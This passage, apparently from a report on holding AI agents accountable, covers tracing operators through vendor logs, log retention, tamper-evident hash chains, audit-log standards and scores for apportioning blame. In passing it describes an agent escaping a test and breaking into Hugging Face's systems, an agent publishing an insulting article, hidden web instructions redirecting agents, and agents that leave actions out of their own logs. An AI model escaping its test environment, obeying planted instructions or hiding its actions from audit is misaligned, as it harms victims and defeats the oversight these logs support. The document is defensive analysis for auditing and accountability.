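The method does not work for an agent whose operator runs the model on their own hardware, because no vendor has a log. Shambaugh wrote that OpenClaw agents run on a blend of commercial and open models, so an operator could realistically avoid the method this way. Chocron and colleagues reply that the most capable models are available only through vendors, and that even criminals use vendors for that reason. This is a good argument about sophisticated attacks, but writing an insulting article takes much less skill,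 and a model on a home computer can do it.

If an operator uses several vendors, each vendor's log records only part of what happened. One vendor might confirm that an agent on its servers had read Shambaugh's comment, while the instruction to write the article, if there was one, had gone to a competitor. All the vendors would have to take part, but the proposal doesn't require them to.

A match identifies an account, but the account holder may not be the person responsible. Someone may have stolen the account's access key, or an employee may have used the company's key. Hidden instructions on a web page can also redirect an agent, in which case the account holder is running the agent but an outsider caused the harm. The session log may help distinguish these cases because it includes the text the agent read. A vendor should therefore preserve the whole session log, not just the customer's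 name.

The authority has to trust the vendor's search, as the Key Largo plaintiffs had to trust Tesla's search of its servers. The protocol assumes an honest vendor, but a vendor whose own model misbehaved has reasons to report finding nothing. The authority could check by running its own test agent on the vendor's service, showing it a marker, and seeing whether the vendor's search finds the marker.

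People who ask a vendor to identify an agent's owner could also abuse the process. A shop that dislikes agents comparing its prices, or a company that wants to know who is collecting evidence against it, could describe the agent as harmful and ask for a name. Chocron and colleagues would have vendors accept only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, limit their number and log them. Even with these safeguards, a platform's abuse team is a private body with its own interests. It makes sense to let the team trigger a warning or a suspension, but to require a court's permission before the vendor reveals the customer's identity.

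### Identifying agents in advance

The alternative is to make agents identifiable before anything goes wrong. AI Frontiers argues for identifiers that tie an agent's actions to a registered record of the agent and the person or organisation behind it. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving each running instance its own identifier, which could matter for liability if someone hijacked one of them.

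With such a system, Shambaugh could have looked up a registration number or passed it to GitHub, without anyone searching private conversations. The system would still work if logs were deleted, and it would work for models on home computers if platforms rejected agents without an identifier. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require traceability before harm occurs, so that courts don't have to improvise afterwards. Registration fits that aim better than a search that begins with a complaint.

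The people most worth finding have the least reason to register. MJ Rathbun presented itself as an AI agent, but an operator who expected trouble could have passed it off as human. A register also depends on its identity checks. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers found that about 17,000 people controlled all the accounts, an average of 88 agents each, and that one agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. Strict identity checks would fix this, but they would also end anonymity for many people who do nothing wrong with their agents. Tracing avoids that because it is used only when someone has complained about an agent.

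In July 2026, an OpenAI agent that had escaped from a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Chocron and colleagues, Hugging Face detected the attack and OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its test, but Hugging Face could not tell from the traffic whom to contact. An identifier in the traffic would have shown this and might have saved time, but an agent that has escaped from its test environment may also have left behind whatever was supposed to attach the identifier. Hugging Face's chief executive has since called for companies to disclose such attacks by their agents, as The Next Web's *Hugging Face’s CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks* reports, though disclosure would help victims only when the company knows that the agent is its own.

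Registration works better for companies that deploy agents openly and want others to trust them. Tracing is more likely to identify an anonymous operator like MJ Rathbun's, as long as the logs still exist.

### How long vendors keep their logs

Under its standard terms in 2025, OpenAI kept text exchanged between its models and other software for up to 30 days, and approved customers could arrange for it to keep none. Anthropic could keep exchanges for up to two years if its systems had flagged them as violating its usage policy, but an angry blog post might not trigger a flag.

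Keeping logs for 30 days would have allowed enough time for a quick search in the matplotlib case, but not for going through the courts. When Shambaugh described the chain of subpoenas to Weiss on 9 March, a log from the night of the article would have been only a few days from deletion.

Keeping everything for longer would solve this. OpenAI had to do so in 2025, when The New York Times and other publishers were suing it for copyright infringement in a New York court. The publishers feared that users who had read paywalled articles through ChatGPT would delete the evidence. On 13 May, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The order did not affect customers of ChatGPT Enterprise or those with zero-retention agreements.

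OpenAI objected that the publishers were speculating about lost evidence and that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to people not involved in the lawsuit. The district judge, Sidney Stein, rejected the objection in June. The two sides later agreed to end the arrangement, and Wang approved this in October. OpenAI's general duty to preserve newly deleted data ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving data from certain accounts that the publishers had singled out.

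OpenAI had a commercial interest in resisting the order, but its objection was sound. The court made it keep the private conversations of millions of people because a few might have been relevant. Tracing an agent requires keeping far less data. If an authority sends the vendor a marker and a time window within days of the incident, the vendor can preserve the matching sessions and delete everything else on schedule. A short default retention period and a fast way to freeze particular sessions would protect most users' privacy and still help most victims who act quickly. They would not help someone who discovers an article two months after an agent published it, unless the agent is still running and can be shown a new marker.

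## Making an agent's log tamper-evident

A vendor that preserves an agent's session after an incident still has to show that nobody edited the log beforehand. MJ Rathbun's operator would have had the same problem with the agent's message history. A tamper-evident log lets an outsider detect later changes, though it does not prevent them. The basic technique is much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording agent runs, traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping.

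### A chain of hashes

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to find two texts that share a hash. Someone who has kept only a document's hash can therefore check years later whether a copy matches the original.

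In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also depends on the hash before it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, give the formula

Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ),

where Xᵢ is the new entry, Cᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ means "followed by" and H is the hash function.

A toy hash function makes this easy to check by hand. Write the previous hash and the new entry next to each other as one number, divide it by 997 and keep the remainder. Suppose an agent reads 40 files, deletes 312 and emails 1, and its operator later changes 312 to 12. The chain starts from 000:

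| Entry | Original number | Original hash | Number after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files read | 000040 | 040 | 000040 | 040 |
| Files deleted | 040312 | 432 | 040012 | 132 |
| Files emailed | 432001 | 300 | 132001 | 397 |

If the operator changes only the entry, the hash stored next to it is still 432, but anyone who recalculates it gets 132. If the operator replaces that hash too, the next one no longer matches. To hide the change, the operator has to recalculate every hash from that entry to the end of the log. The result is a consistent chain that ends in 397, and only someone who knows that it used to end in 300 can detect the forgery.

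### Signatures and outside copies

Digital signatures protect the log against outsiders. The log's keeper signs the entries with a secret key, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. An intruder without the secret key cannot forge an entry. But the keeper can still rewrite the whole chain and sign it again, and often has a motive to do so after an accident.

The keeper can rule out this suspicion by giving an outsider a copy of the latest hash. One hash is enough, because it depends on every earlier entry. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that authorises an agent's actions from a separate machine and lets operators copy the latest hash to a public log or to storage that blocks changes. The paper acknowledges that without such a copy, someone with full access to the database could rewrite everything undetected. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes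 a blockchain but accepts that other services could work, such as a timestamping authority, which signs a hash together with the time. Who runs the service matters more than which technology it uses, because if the operator runs it, everyone still has to trust the operator.

A lodged hash protects only the entries that came before it. If an operator lodges a hash every midnight and its agent destroys customer data at 14:00, the operator has ten hours to rewrite the record of it. Lodging a hash every minute shortens that window to at most one minute and takes only 1,440 hashes a day, however many entries the log has. Similarly, Nian and colleagues point out that signing an old log can show that nobody has changed it since, but not that it was accurate when signed. If Tesla had regularly lodged hashes of its server index, a court could have checked whether someone had removed the entry for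 the missing Key Largo snapshot.

### Checking one entry without the whole log

To prove that an entry belongs to a hash chain, the log's keeper has to supply every later entry or its hash. Crosby and Wallach calculate that this means sending an average of 40 million hashes per proof in a log of 80 million events.

A tree of hashes avoids this. The keeper hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single top hash remains. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates the method with four records. To check the third, an investigator needs that record, the hash of the fourth, and the combined hash of the first two. The investigator uses these to recalculate the top hash and compares it with a lodged copy. The other three records stay hidden, so an injured person could receive proof of one entry without access to everything else the agent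 did.

Doubling the log adds only one level to the tree, so 80 million entries fit into 27 levels. Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed about 3 kilobytes of data to prove that an entry was in a log of this size, whereas a chain might need 800 megabytes.

In 2009, Crosby and Wallach adapted hash trees, which already existed, to logs that keep growing and whose keeper nobody trusts. In their design, the keeper can also prove that today's top hash covers the same early entries as last month's. Without such proofs, a keeper could show one history to an auditor and another to a court. They stress that this works only if at least one honest auditor collects hashes and demands proofs, because a keeper who knows that nobody will ever compare a particular hash can alter the entries behind it.

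The best-known logs of this kind are those of Certificate Transparency, which record the certificates that identify secure websites. According to *Right to History* (2026), which applies the same idea to agents, they protect billions of certificates. But website owners always have a reason to check for false certificates in their name, whereas few people have a reason to inspect the log of a small company's agent until something has gone wrong.

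### False and missing entries

A hash chain preserves false entries as well as true ones. If an agent falsely records that the user approved a deletion, the chain proves only that the agent's log contained this statement from the beginning.

A chain also cannot reveal an action that the agent never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Mandato* (2026) claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator, but this can hold only for actions that pass through the system's own checks.

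*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that better cryptography would not reveal actions left out of an agent's log. For example, an agent's log for one month might list two emails, each approved by a person. If the agent also sent a third email without approval and did not log it, the log would be identical, including its hashes and signatures. No method that reads only the log can therefore detect the third email. The proof assumes that whoever writes the log can leave something out, which is hard to deny when an agent keeps its own log.

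*Hearsay*, a preprint Zhao cites, reports an experiment that supports the same conclusion. The researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

Zhao's worked example shows how independent records help. An invented company says a person approves every external email. Its rule requires someone to approve the recipient and attachment beforehand on a separate server. The agent's log is hash-chained, signed and intact, but it lists three emails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway delivered four. The fourth may have come from the agent or from a person using the same account, so nobody can yet say whether the agent broke the rule. For another email, the agent's log shows a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window, but the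 approval server has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, this email alone refutes the company's claim. To confirm the claim, the company would need independent evidence about every email it sent that month.

Each weakness has a partial remedy:

| What an intact chain cannot show | What helps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| That an entry was true when written | A separate program records the action, or the other party issues a receipt | The operator may control both recorders |
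| That the log is complete | Every action has to pass a gateway, which numbers it | An action may bypass the gateway |
| That the keeper did not rebuild the chain before lodging a hash | Early and frequent lodging | The keeper can still rewrite the latest entries |

*aiAuthZ* gives each entry in its log a sequence number, so a missing entry leaves a visible gap. But if an agent numbers its own entries, an action it never logged leaves no gap. If the gateway assigns the numbers instead, the agent's log should contain all of them, and an auditor can look for any that are missing.

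Receipts work well for emails and payments because these reach someone else's computer. When an agent deletes a file on the operator's own machine, the best available record comes from a program that sits between the agent and the files and that the agent cannot change. However, the operator usually runs that program too. A separate draft submitted to the IETF, which develops technical standards for the internet, therefore calls for records that are held by someone independent of the operator and that make omissions detectable.

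### What existing agent software records

*Auditable Agents*, which Nian and colleagues published in April 2026, treats protection against tampering as one of five conditions for a useful log:

| Dimension | What an auditor asks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the agent do? | The log lists a database query but not what the agent asked for |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log leaves out a refusal and the retry that followed |
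| Policy checkability | Did the agent follow the rules? | A rule requires approval, but the log has no field for it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the agent that acted but not the one that delegated the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | An administrator can edit the log unnoticed |

*Auditable Agents* distinguishes four levels of log integrity: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. This scale rates signatures too highly. A log that the operator alone signs and stores reaches the top level, although the operator could rewrite it, and the scale has no level for depositing hashes with an outside party. Zhao, one of the paper's co-authors, corrects part of this in a later paper by separating integrity from completeness.

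Nian and colleagues ran an automated scanner on six well-known open-source agent projects. It reported 617 security problems and classed 269 as critical. In 64 per cent of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it. It is plausible that a program with such basic flaws is unlikely to keep trustworthy records, but this evidence is indirect because the scanner did not measure the records themselves. The count may also be too high. A later version of the scanner produced 680 findings on OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun, and automatic sorting dismissed 615 of them as likely false alarms.

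Their review of earlier research is more direct evidence. Only two of the approaches they surveyed protected records against tampering, and none covered all five dimensions.

A test system called Aegis shows that better records are feasible. It intercepts each action before the agent carries it out, checks it against rules, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It writes the action, its details and the decision to a signed hash chain. In tests, Aegis blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless actions. The median delay over 1,000 actions was 8.3 milliseconds, and 95 per cent of the delays were 14.7 milliseconds or less. Checking 100 actions would add less than a second in total, while a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to produce a single response.

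Aegis records which agent acted and in which session, but not the full chain of people and agents behind the action. Nian and colleagues also acknowledge that they built all the tools in the study themselves and have not yet audited a real deployment from start to finish.

The researchers also tested what an investigator can recover without a log. Their method hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so that someone with the key can tell which agent wrote each part of a joint text. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text correctly. After the researchers removed all agent identifiers, the method identified the right agent only 22 to 24 per cent of the time. Even perfect attribution would not show who approved the action.

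### A proposed standard format

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for agent logs. It is an individual draft submitted to the IETF. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF has not endorsed this one. This version expires in February 2027 unless a new one replaces it.

Every entry must have 12 fields, and 15 more are optional:

| Purpose | Mandatory fields | Optional fields |
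|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Agent's identifier, software version, how far others have verified its identity | Language model used; human override |
| What happened | Time, type of action, details, outcome, whether the entry was written before, during or after the action | Hashes of the input, the output and the full content; reasons for a refusal; risk score; duration; cost; sanctions check; country |
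| Place in the log | Entry number, session number, number of the previous entry, hash of the previous entry | Single-use number to expose copied entries |
| Evidence | – | Signature, outside timestamp, identity of the program that wrote the entry |

These fields do not reliably distinguish a human's act from an agent's. The format has seven types of action, such as calling a tool, delegating a task or making a decision, and all describe things that happen to or through the agent. A "decision" can have the value "approve", but this records the agent's own decision. In the draft's example of a £500 payment, the agent itself approves the transfer, and a hurried reader could mistake that entry for a person's consent.

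An "escalation" entry shows that the agent referred a matter upwards, either to a person or to another system. The format defines no entry for the answer. If Priya Nair's company used this format, the log could show that her agent asked her about deleting the billing environment and then deleted it. There would be no standard place to record her click two seconds after the request, though a developer could add a field for it.

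The human override field is the exception. It records who intervened, by pseudonym or role if possible, why they did, and what the agent would have done otherwise. That last detail would be very useful for judging fault, and the UN's recorder for automated cars has no equivalent. But the field is optional, so when it is missing, the log does not show whether nobody intervened or the developer did not use the field. There is also no mandatory field for the person who started the agent, so a complete log in this format could still omit the name of MJ Rathbun's operator.

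Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025) suggest a better way to treat approvals in *AGENTSAFE*. Their untested framework records a person's decision to approve, modify or refuse a risky action as a separate protected entry. AIMS, a more official IETF working-group draft, is stricter about what counts as approval. Zhao reports that AIMS does not treat a click in the agent's own interface as an authorisation by itself. But the minimum log fields in AIMS leave out details such as an email's recipient, so a reader might know that someone authorised an email but not who it was addressed to.

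Sharif's format is stronger on timing. An entry written after an action cannot prove that anyone checked the action beforehand, so the current version requires systems that EU law classes as high-risk to log the authorisation before the agent changes anything outside itself, and to log the result afterwards. However, the program that writes the log also records the time of each entry, so a program designed to deceive could backdate a late entry. An outside timestamp would expose this, but the format makes outside timestamps optional.

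The draft also recommends that a separate program write the log once an outside authority has confirmed the agent's identity. Sharif argues that such a program has no incentive to leave anything out. This is true if another organisation runs it. If the agent's operator also runs the program, keeping it separate protects against a faulty agent but not a dishonest operator. An appendix comes closer to solving this by recommending that a compliance team or an outside auditor control an unchangeable second copy of the log.

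### What developers and operators should record

The ten principles from the Singapore meeting divide responsibility for logs. Developers should build logs that capture the agent's inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs and results. They should also include reasoning traces that show which plans the agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. Users should be able to inspect what the agent did on their behalf. Operators should adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs, make them tamper-evident, and set up alerts that help them respond to incidents. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep the records consistent across organisations.

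This division is practical, because developers know what their software can record and operators know which actions are risky in their business. But it leaves protection against tampering to operators, who may be at fault themselves, and the guidance on auditability contains no instruction to store hashes with anyone else. It also has no legal force. EU law will require some high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it does not specify which records would settle a dispute.

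### Cost and confidential content

Computing power is a minor part of the cost. Sharif estimates that hashing and signing take about 2 milliseconds per entry. An outside timestamp takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, but one timestamp can cover a whole batch of entries. If an agent writes 10,000 entries a day, its log would grow by at most about 7 gigabytes a year. The larger costs are storing the content behind the hashes, running an independent recorder and paying people to check the results. These costs are modest for an agent that can delete a company's customer data, but would be excessive for one that sorts holiday photos.

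Confidentiality is a more serious objection, because a log detailed enough to settle a dispute may contain trade secrets, passwords or medical records. Sharif's draft bans raw inputs and outputs from the log and allows only their hashes. Such a log can confirm that a copy someone else has kept is accurate. If Replit had logged a hash of Jason Lemkin's instruction to freeze the code, he could have proved its exact wording from his own saved text. But if nobody has kept the text, it can't be recovered from the hash, and the hash of a command doesn't show what the command deleted. The draft allows operators to keep the raw data in a separate system, so the log's usefulness depends on how well they preserve that data.

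Hashes also hide short texts badly. Someone who has the hash of a four-digit code can find the code by hashing all 10,000 possibilities and seeing which one matches. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the keeper stores the number safely for later checks.

Encryption keeps the content recoverable. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts entries by default and lets the operator disclose them one at a time, so a court could read the entries about a deletion without seeing the rest of the agent's work. To reconcile the log with privacy law, *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted content when the retention period ends but keeps the hashes and the decisions, so the chain remains verifiable. Sharif's format instead replaces a deleted entry with a marker that includes the original hash and the reason for the deletion. An operator could use either method to destroy damaging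 content on the pretext of protecting privacy, but the log would still show that content had been erased.

An operator could also destroy the content less visibly by losing the decryption key. A second key holder, such as an insurer or an outside auditor, would prevent this. To protect confidentiality, the operator could keep the encrypted log and give the other party only the key, so neither could read the log alone. The operator could still delete the log, so the key holder would also need an encrypted copy that it could open only under agreed conditions, such as a court order.

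## From a complete log to shares of responsibility

An investigator who reads an agent's complete, unaltered log learns what everyone did and when, but can't assign fault from that alone. Fault also depends on which acts made a difference, and judging that requires knowing what would have happened if someone had acted otherwise.

Courts usually start with the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test works well in simple cases. For example, suppose a company's AI agent can delete files only after an employee approves. The agent requests to delete a folder, an employee approves, and the folder turns out to hold the only copy of the customer records. The records would have survived if either the agent had not made the request or the employee had not approved it, so both acts are causes.

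### Where the but-for test breaks

Now suppose that two employees receive the request, that one approval is enough, and that both approve. If only one of them had refused, the deletion would still have gone ahead. Under the test, neither approval therefore counts as a cause of the loss, although the software would have blocked the deletion if both employees had refused.

The test also fails when one act causes harm that a later act would have caused anyway. Two agents receive the same mistaken instruction, and one deletes the records at 14:00:01. The other sends the same command two seconds later and finds nothing left to delete. Without the first command, the second would have deleted the records at 14:00:03, so under the test the first agent is not responsible, even though it deleted them.

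A failure to intervene causes the opposite problem, which is that the test finds too many causes. An employee whose job is to watch the agent sees a warning and doesn't press the stop button. Pressing it would have saved the records, but any colleague with access to the button could also have saved them by pressing it, including one who was at lunch. The log doesn't help narrow down the causes because it has no entry for an act that never happened. Someone has to establish who had a duty to act, as the regulators did for the Citigroup desk that did not escalate its alerts.

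*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares a mathematical approach to such cases with a legal one, Richard Wright's NESS test. Under NESS, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that actually held. The agent's command and the first employee's approval were together sufficient for the deletion, and the approval was a necessary part of that pair. The same is true of the second employee's approval, so both approvals are causes. The late command is not a cause, because the records no longer existed when it arrived. But NESS only determines whether each act was a cause, not how much it mattered.

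### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes or no with a score:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that party. If it already depends on them, k is 0 and they score 1. If no changes would make it depend on them, they score 0. For example, when a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote decided the result, so each voter scores 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each of the six winning voters scores 1 because each of their votes was decisive.

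In the first version of the deletion, with one employee, both the command and the approval were necessary, so the agent and the employee each score 1. In the version with two employees, the outcome depends on either employee's approval only if the other refuses. That is one change, so k is 1 and each employee scores 1/2. The agent still scores 1, because the deletion would not have happened without its command.

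| Approval rule, and who approved | Agent | Each approver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver, who approved | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Either of two is enough; both approved | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Two must approve; both did | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Any one of five is enough; all approved | 1 | 1/5 | 2 |

The totals show that these scores are not shares. A jury's percentages have to add up to 100, so when the Key Largo jury assigned 33 per cent to Tesla, the other 67 went to the driver. Dividing each score in the second row by the total would give the agent 50 per cent and each employee 25, but using those figures to divide damages is an extra assumption that the formula doesn't justify. The agent's score also has to be assigned to its operator or developer, and the formula doesn't determine which.

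The last row shows a weakness in the formula. Five people who approve a request without reading it are each as careless as a single approver who does the same, yet each scores only a fifth as much. A company could lower everyone's score by sending requests to more people. The formula measures how close each act came to deciding the outcome, not how badly the person behaved.

People's judgments seem to follow this pattern to some extent. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado, in which groups played a triangle-counting game and participants judged how responsible each member was for the result. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted those judgments better than either a simple counterfactual model or a model based on how far off each player's count was.

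### Finding the decisive step automatically

An agent's log can run to hundreds of steps, so researchers have tried using language models to find the cause of a failure, a task they call automated failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) started this work with a benchmark named Who&When, which contains 184 failures by 127 multi-agent systems. A typical failure is a wrong answer to a practical question that requires searching the web or reading files.

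For each failure, a program has to identify the responsible agent and the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This is a but-for test that counts only the earliest qualifying error, so even a shared failure is attributed to one agent. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the cases, and each was unsure of about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels, so an answer that differs from a label isn't always wrong.

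The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time. A different method was best at naming the step and was right 14.2 per cent of the time, compared with an average of about 12 per cent for random guessing.

Accuracy has improved a good deal since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results. Its method maps how each step used the output of earlier ones and follows errors along those links. It identified the right agent in 72.3 per cent of cases and the right step in 52.7 per cent. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the same figure for agents and 50.0 per cent for steps.

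Results depend heavily on the test conditions. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, reran ten other methods under a common set-up. None found the right step more than 44.6 per cent of the time, while their own method found it 46.7 per cent of the time. They gave the models the correct answer to each question, which an investigator may not have. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, withheld the answer. Their method, which checks whether an agent introduced, passed on or repaired an error, still found the right step in 86 of the 184 cases (46.7 per cent).

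Long logs remain difficult. On a benchmark whose logs average 156 steps, Luo and colleagues' method found the exact step at most 23.6 per cent of the time, and came within five steps of it about 36 per cent of the time.

Some published figures are much higher, but they mostly come from tests in which researchers planted an error in a run. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, and Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained programs to rank the steps of a log by how likely each was to be the decisive one. Both did far better on planted errors than on natural failures:

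| Method | Exact step, natural failures | Exact step, planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 52.7% | 80.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | 31.0% and 54.0% | 56.6% to 80.9% |
| Jin and colleagues | 33.3% and 45.4% | 91.4% |
| Duan and colleagues | 27.1% | 90.9% |

The pairs of figures are for the hand-built and automatically generated systems in Who&When, and Duan and colleagues' natural failures come from a different benchmark. Part of the gap comes from training, because their program was trained on 6,257 failures with planted errors but only 218 natural ones. Planted errors can also leave accidental clues. Guo and colleagues found that in 636 of 811 runs by one system, the planted step was the only one that did not match the system's own progress notes, and they removed those notes before testing. A program can also score well because the correct answers are often in the same position.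 According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a program that always names the last step is right 96 per cent of the time on one set of customer-service failures.

A tool that picks the wrong step nearly half the time can still help a developer decide where to look first, but it is far too unreliable to support a finding of fault.

### Running the events again

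Reading the log more carefully may not be enough to establish what caused a failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody can tell from a finished transcript whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They want investigators to restore the system to the moment in question, change only the suspected cause, and let the agent continue.

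In their own test, Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes fail at random, and restored five copies of each. The copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved states left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that too, every copy matched the original. A log can therefore be a complete account of what happened and still lack what an investigator needs to rerun the events.

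A model on a vendor's servers can produce different outputs from the same input, so an investigator may be unable to repeat a run exactly. The investigator can instead repeat each version of the run many times and compare how often the harm occurs. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents, varies the model, the instructions and the tools separately where feasible. It labels a failure "multi-cause or unknown" when it can't isolate the cause, an option that Who&When doesn't offer.

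Replay works only for the machine's side of a shared action. An investigator can restore an agent to its state at 14:02 and show it a different instruction, but can't do the same with the employee who approved its request. The investigator has to judge whether that person would have refused a clearer request. Investigators in Tempe faced the same limit with Vasquez and could test only what an alert driver would have seen.

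### Audita

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) combines replay with degrees of responsibility. Its system relies on a signed, tamper-evident record in which senders state the intended effect of every command. It then assigns responsibility in two steps.

The first is a "production gate". Audita checks whether each command's intended effect actually occurred and contributed to the harm, and discards the commands for which it did not. The second step grades the rest with the formula

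ρ = 1/(|X| + |W|),

where X is a minimal set of acts whose reversal would have prevented the harm, W is the set of other facts that the calculation holds fixed, and the bars mean "number of items in". With two employees, either of whose approvals was enough, preventing the deletion by changing approvals means reversing both. X therefore contains two acts, W is empty, and each employee scores 1/2, as in Chockler and Halpern's formula. Audita then replays the incident with the suspected cause removed, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls.

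| Pattern | But-for test | Audita |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two approvals was enough | Clears both approvers | 1/2 each |
| A second deletion arrived too late | Clears the agent that deleted the records | First agent 1, second agent 0 |
| A supervisor failed to press stop | Includes everyone who could have pressed it | Includes only those with a registered duty to press it |

A list of commands doesn't provide the evidence the gate needs. Du and Chen built pairs of incidents that had identical transcripts but differed in one fact: in one incident of each pair, a lockout had stopped the second command from having any effect. A method that reads only the transcript has to give the same answer for both incidents, so it gets one wrong. In the deletion example, the log would have to show how many files each command removed.

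Audita's verdict has four parts taken from the law of negligence: duty, breach, causation and harm. Audita can therefore report that the agent whose command came late broke a rule but did not cause the harm. Du and Chen say the result is an input to human and legal judgment and does not apportion legal liability.

The first test of Audita used a team of language models that solve school maths problems, with a planner, three solvers, a model that combines their answers and a verifier. Each method's error was the distance between its scores and the correct ones, so 0 is perfect. A language model acting as judge, as in Who&When, had an error of 0.589. Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages what each party adds across all possible combinations, had an error of 0.223. Audita's error was 0.159, without access to the right answers to the maths problems. On the smallest of the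 three models tested, however, Shapley values did better than Audita, by 0.041 to 0.111.

Between 95 and 98 per cent of these failures were joint. A solver made a mistake, and the model that combined the answers did not stop that mistake from deciding the result, as it was supposed to. Du and Chen found signs of the same pattern in Who&When itself. In 58.7 per cent of its cases, a verifier or coordinator did not flag the decisive error and is not named as the culprit.

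For the second test, Du and Chen simulated robot accidents, with patterns based on 42 public accident records. They derived the correct answers from the same theory of responsibility that Audita uses. Audita's scores matched those answers exactly in all five patterns they compared, while the judges' average error was between 0.30 and 0.34. The test shows that Audita carries out the calculation properly, but not whether a court would agree with the theory.

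The results for accidents that were nobody's fault are more worrying for anyone who wants to use a language model as an investigator. Audita assigned no blame in 300 such cases. The language-model judges named a culprit every time, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer. The judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, is old by current standards, and newer ones may blame someone less often.

On Who&When, whose logs nobody can replay, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent in 40.8 per cent of cases and the right step in 32.1 per cent. That is no better overall than an ordinary judge using the same model, so Audita's advantage comes from replay and from information about everyone's duties. Replay also limits it to fairly small incidents. A query takes about one second with 8 interacting acts and 62 seconds with 14, and the time roughly doubles with each added act. At that rate, a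 query with 30 acts would take about seven weeks.

### What a causal score leaves out

The main objection to all such scores is that causation is only part of fault. In Tempe, an attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe, and so would the Volvo braking system that Uber had arranged to switch off. Vasquez's inattention and Uber's decision could therefore both score 1. But nobody could tell from the scores which was worse, because they leave out what each party had a duty to do, what it could foresee, and who designed the situation.

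A causal score can mislead when someone manipulates it. Du and Chen simulated a malicious insider who issues a harmful command only if a particular innocent party has sent a message. That message is then a but-for cause of the harm. In all 600 simulated incidents, the innocent party's causal score rose to 1.

Audita considers duty separately from causation. It finds a party culpable only if the party both contributed to the harm and breached a duty of its own, and by that standard it cleared the victim in all 600 incidents. Halpern's review describes another way to bring in norms, by refining the definition of causation to account for what is normal or typical. For example, an employee who ignores an alarm departs from what is normal, unlike a colleague who is at lunch.

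But someone has to write the list of duties. When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, they reached a different verdict on who was culpable in about 70 per cent of cases. Much of the dispute is therefore about the list instead of the calculation. This is still an improvement if the parties agree on the list before anything goes wrong, as trading firms must do with their criteria for naming a person or an algorithm.

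To account for foreseeability, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, roughly the responsibility a person could have expected to bear given what they knew. Suppose an employee approves a script, believing there is a 1 in 50 chance that it will delete live records. The employee's responsibility is 1 if the script deletes them, because the approval was necessary for the harm, and 0 if there is no harm. The degree of blame is therefore 0.02, but it would be close to 1 if the request had said "delete all customer records". Because the measure uses the person's own beliefs, it gives a low score to people who never think about risks. A court would do better to use the beliefs a reasonable person would have had after reading the request.

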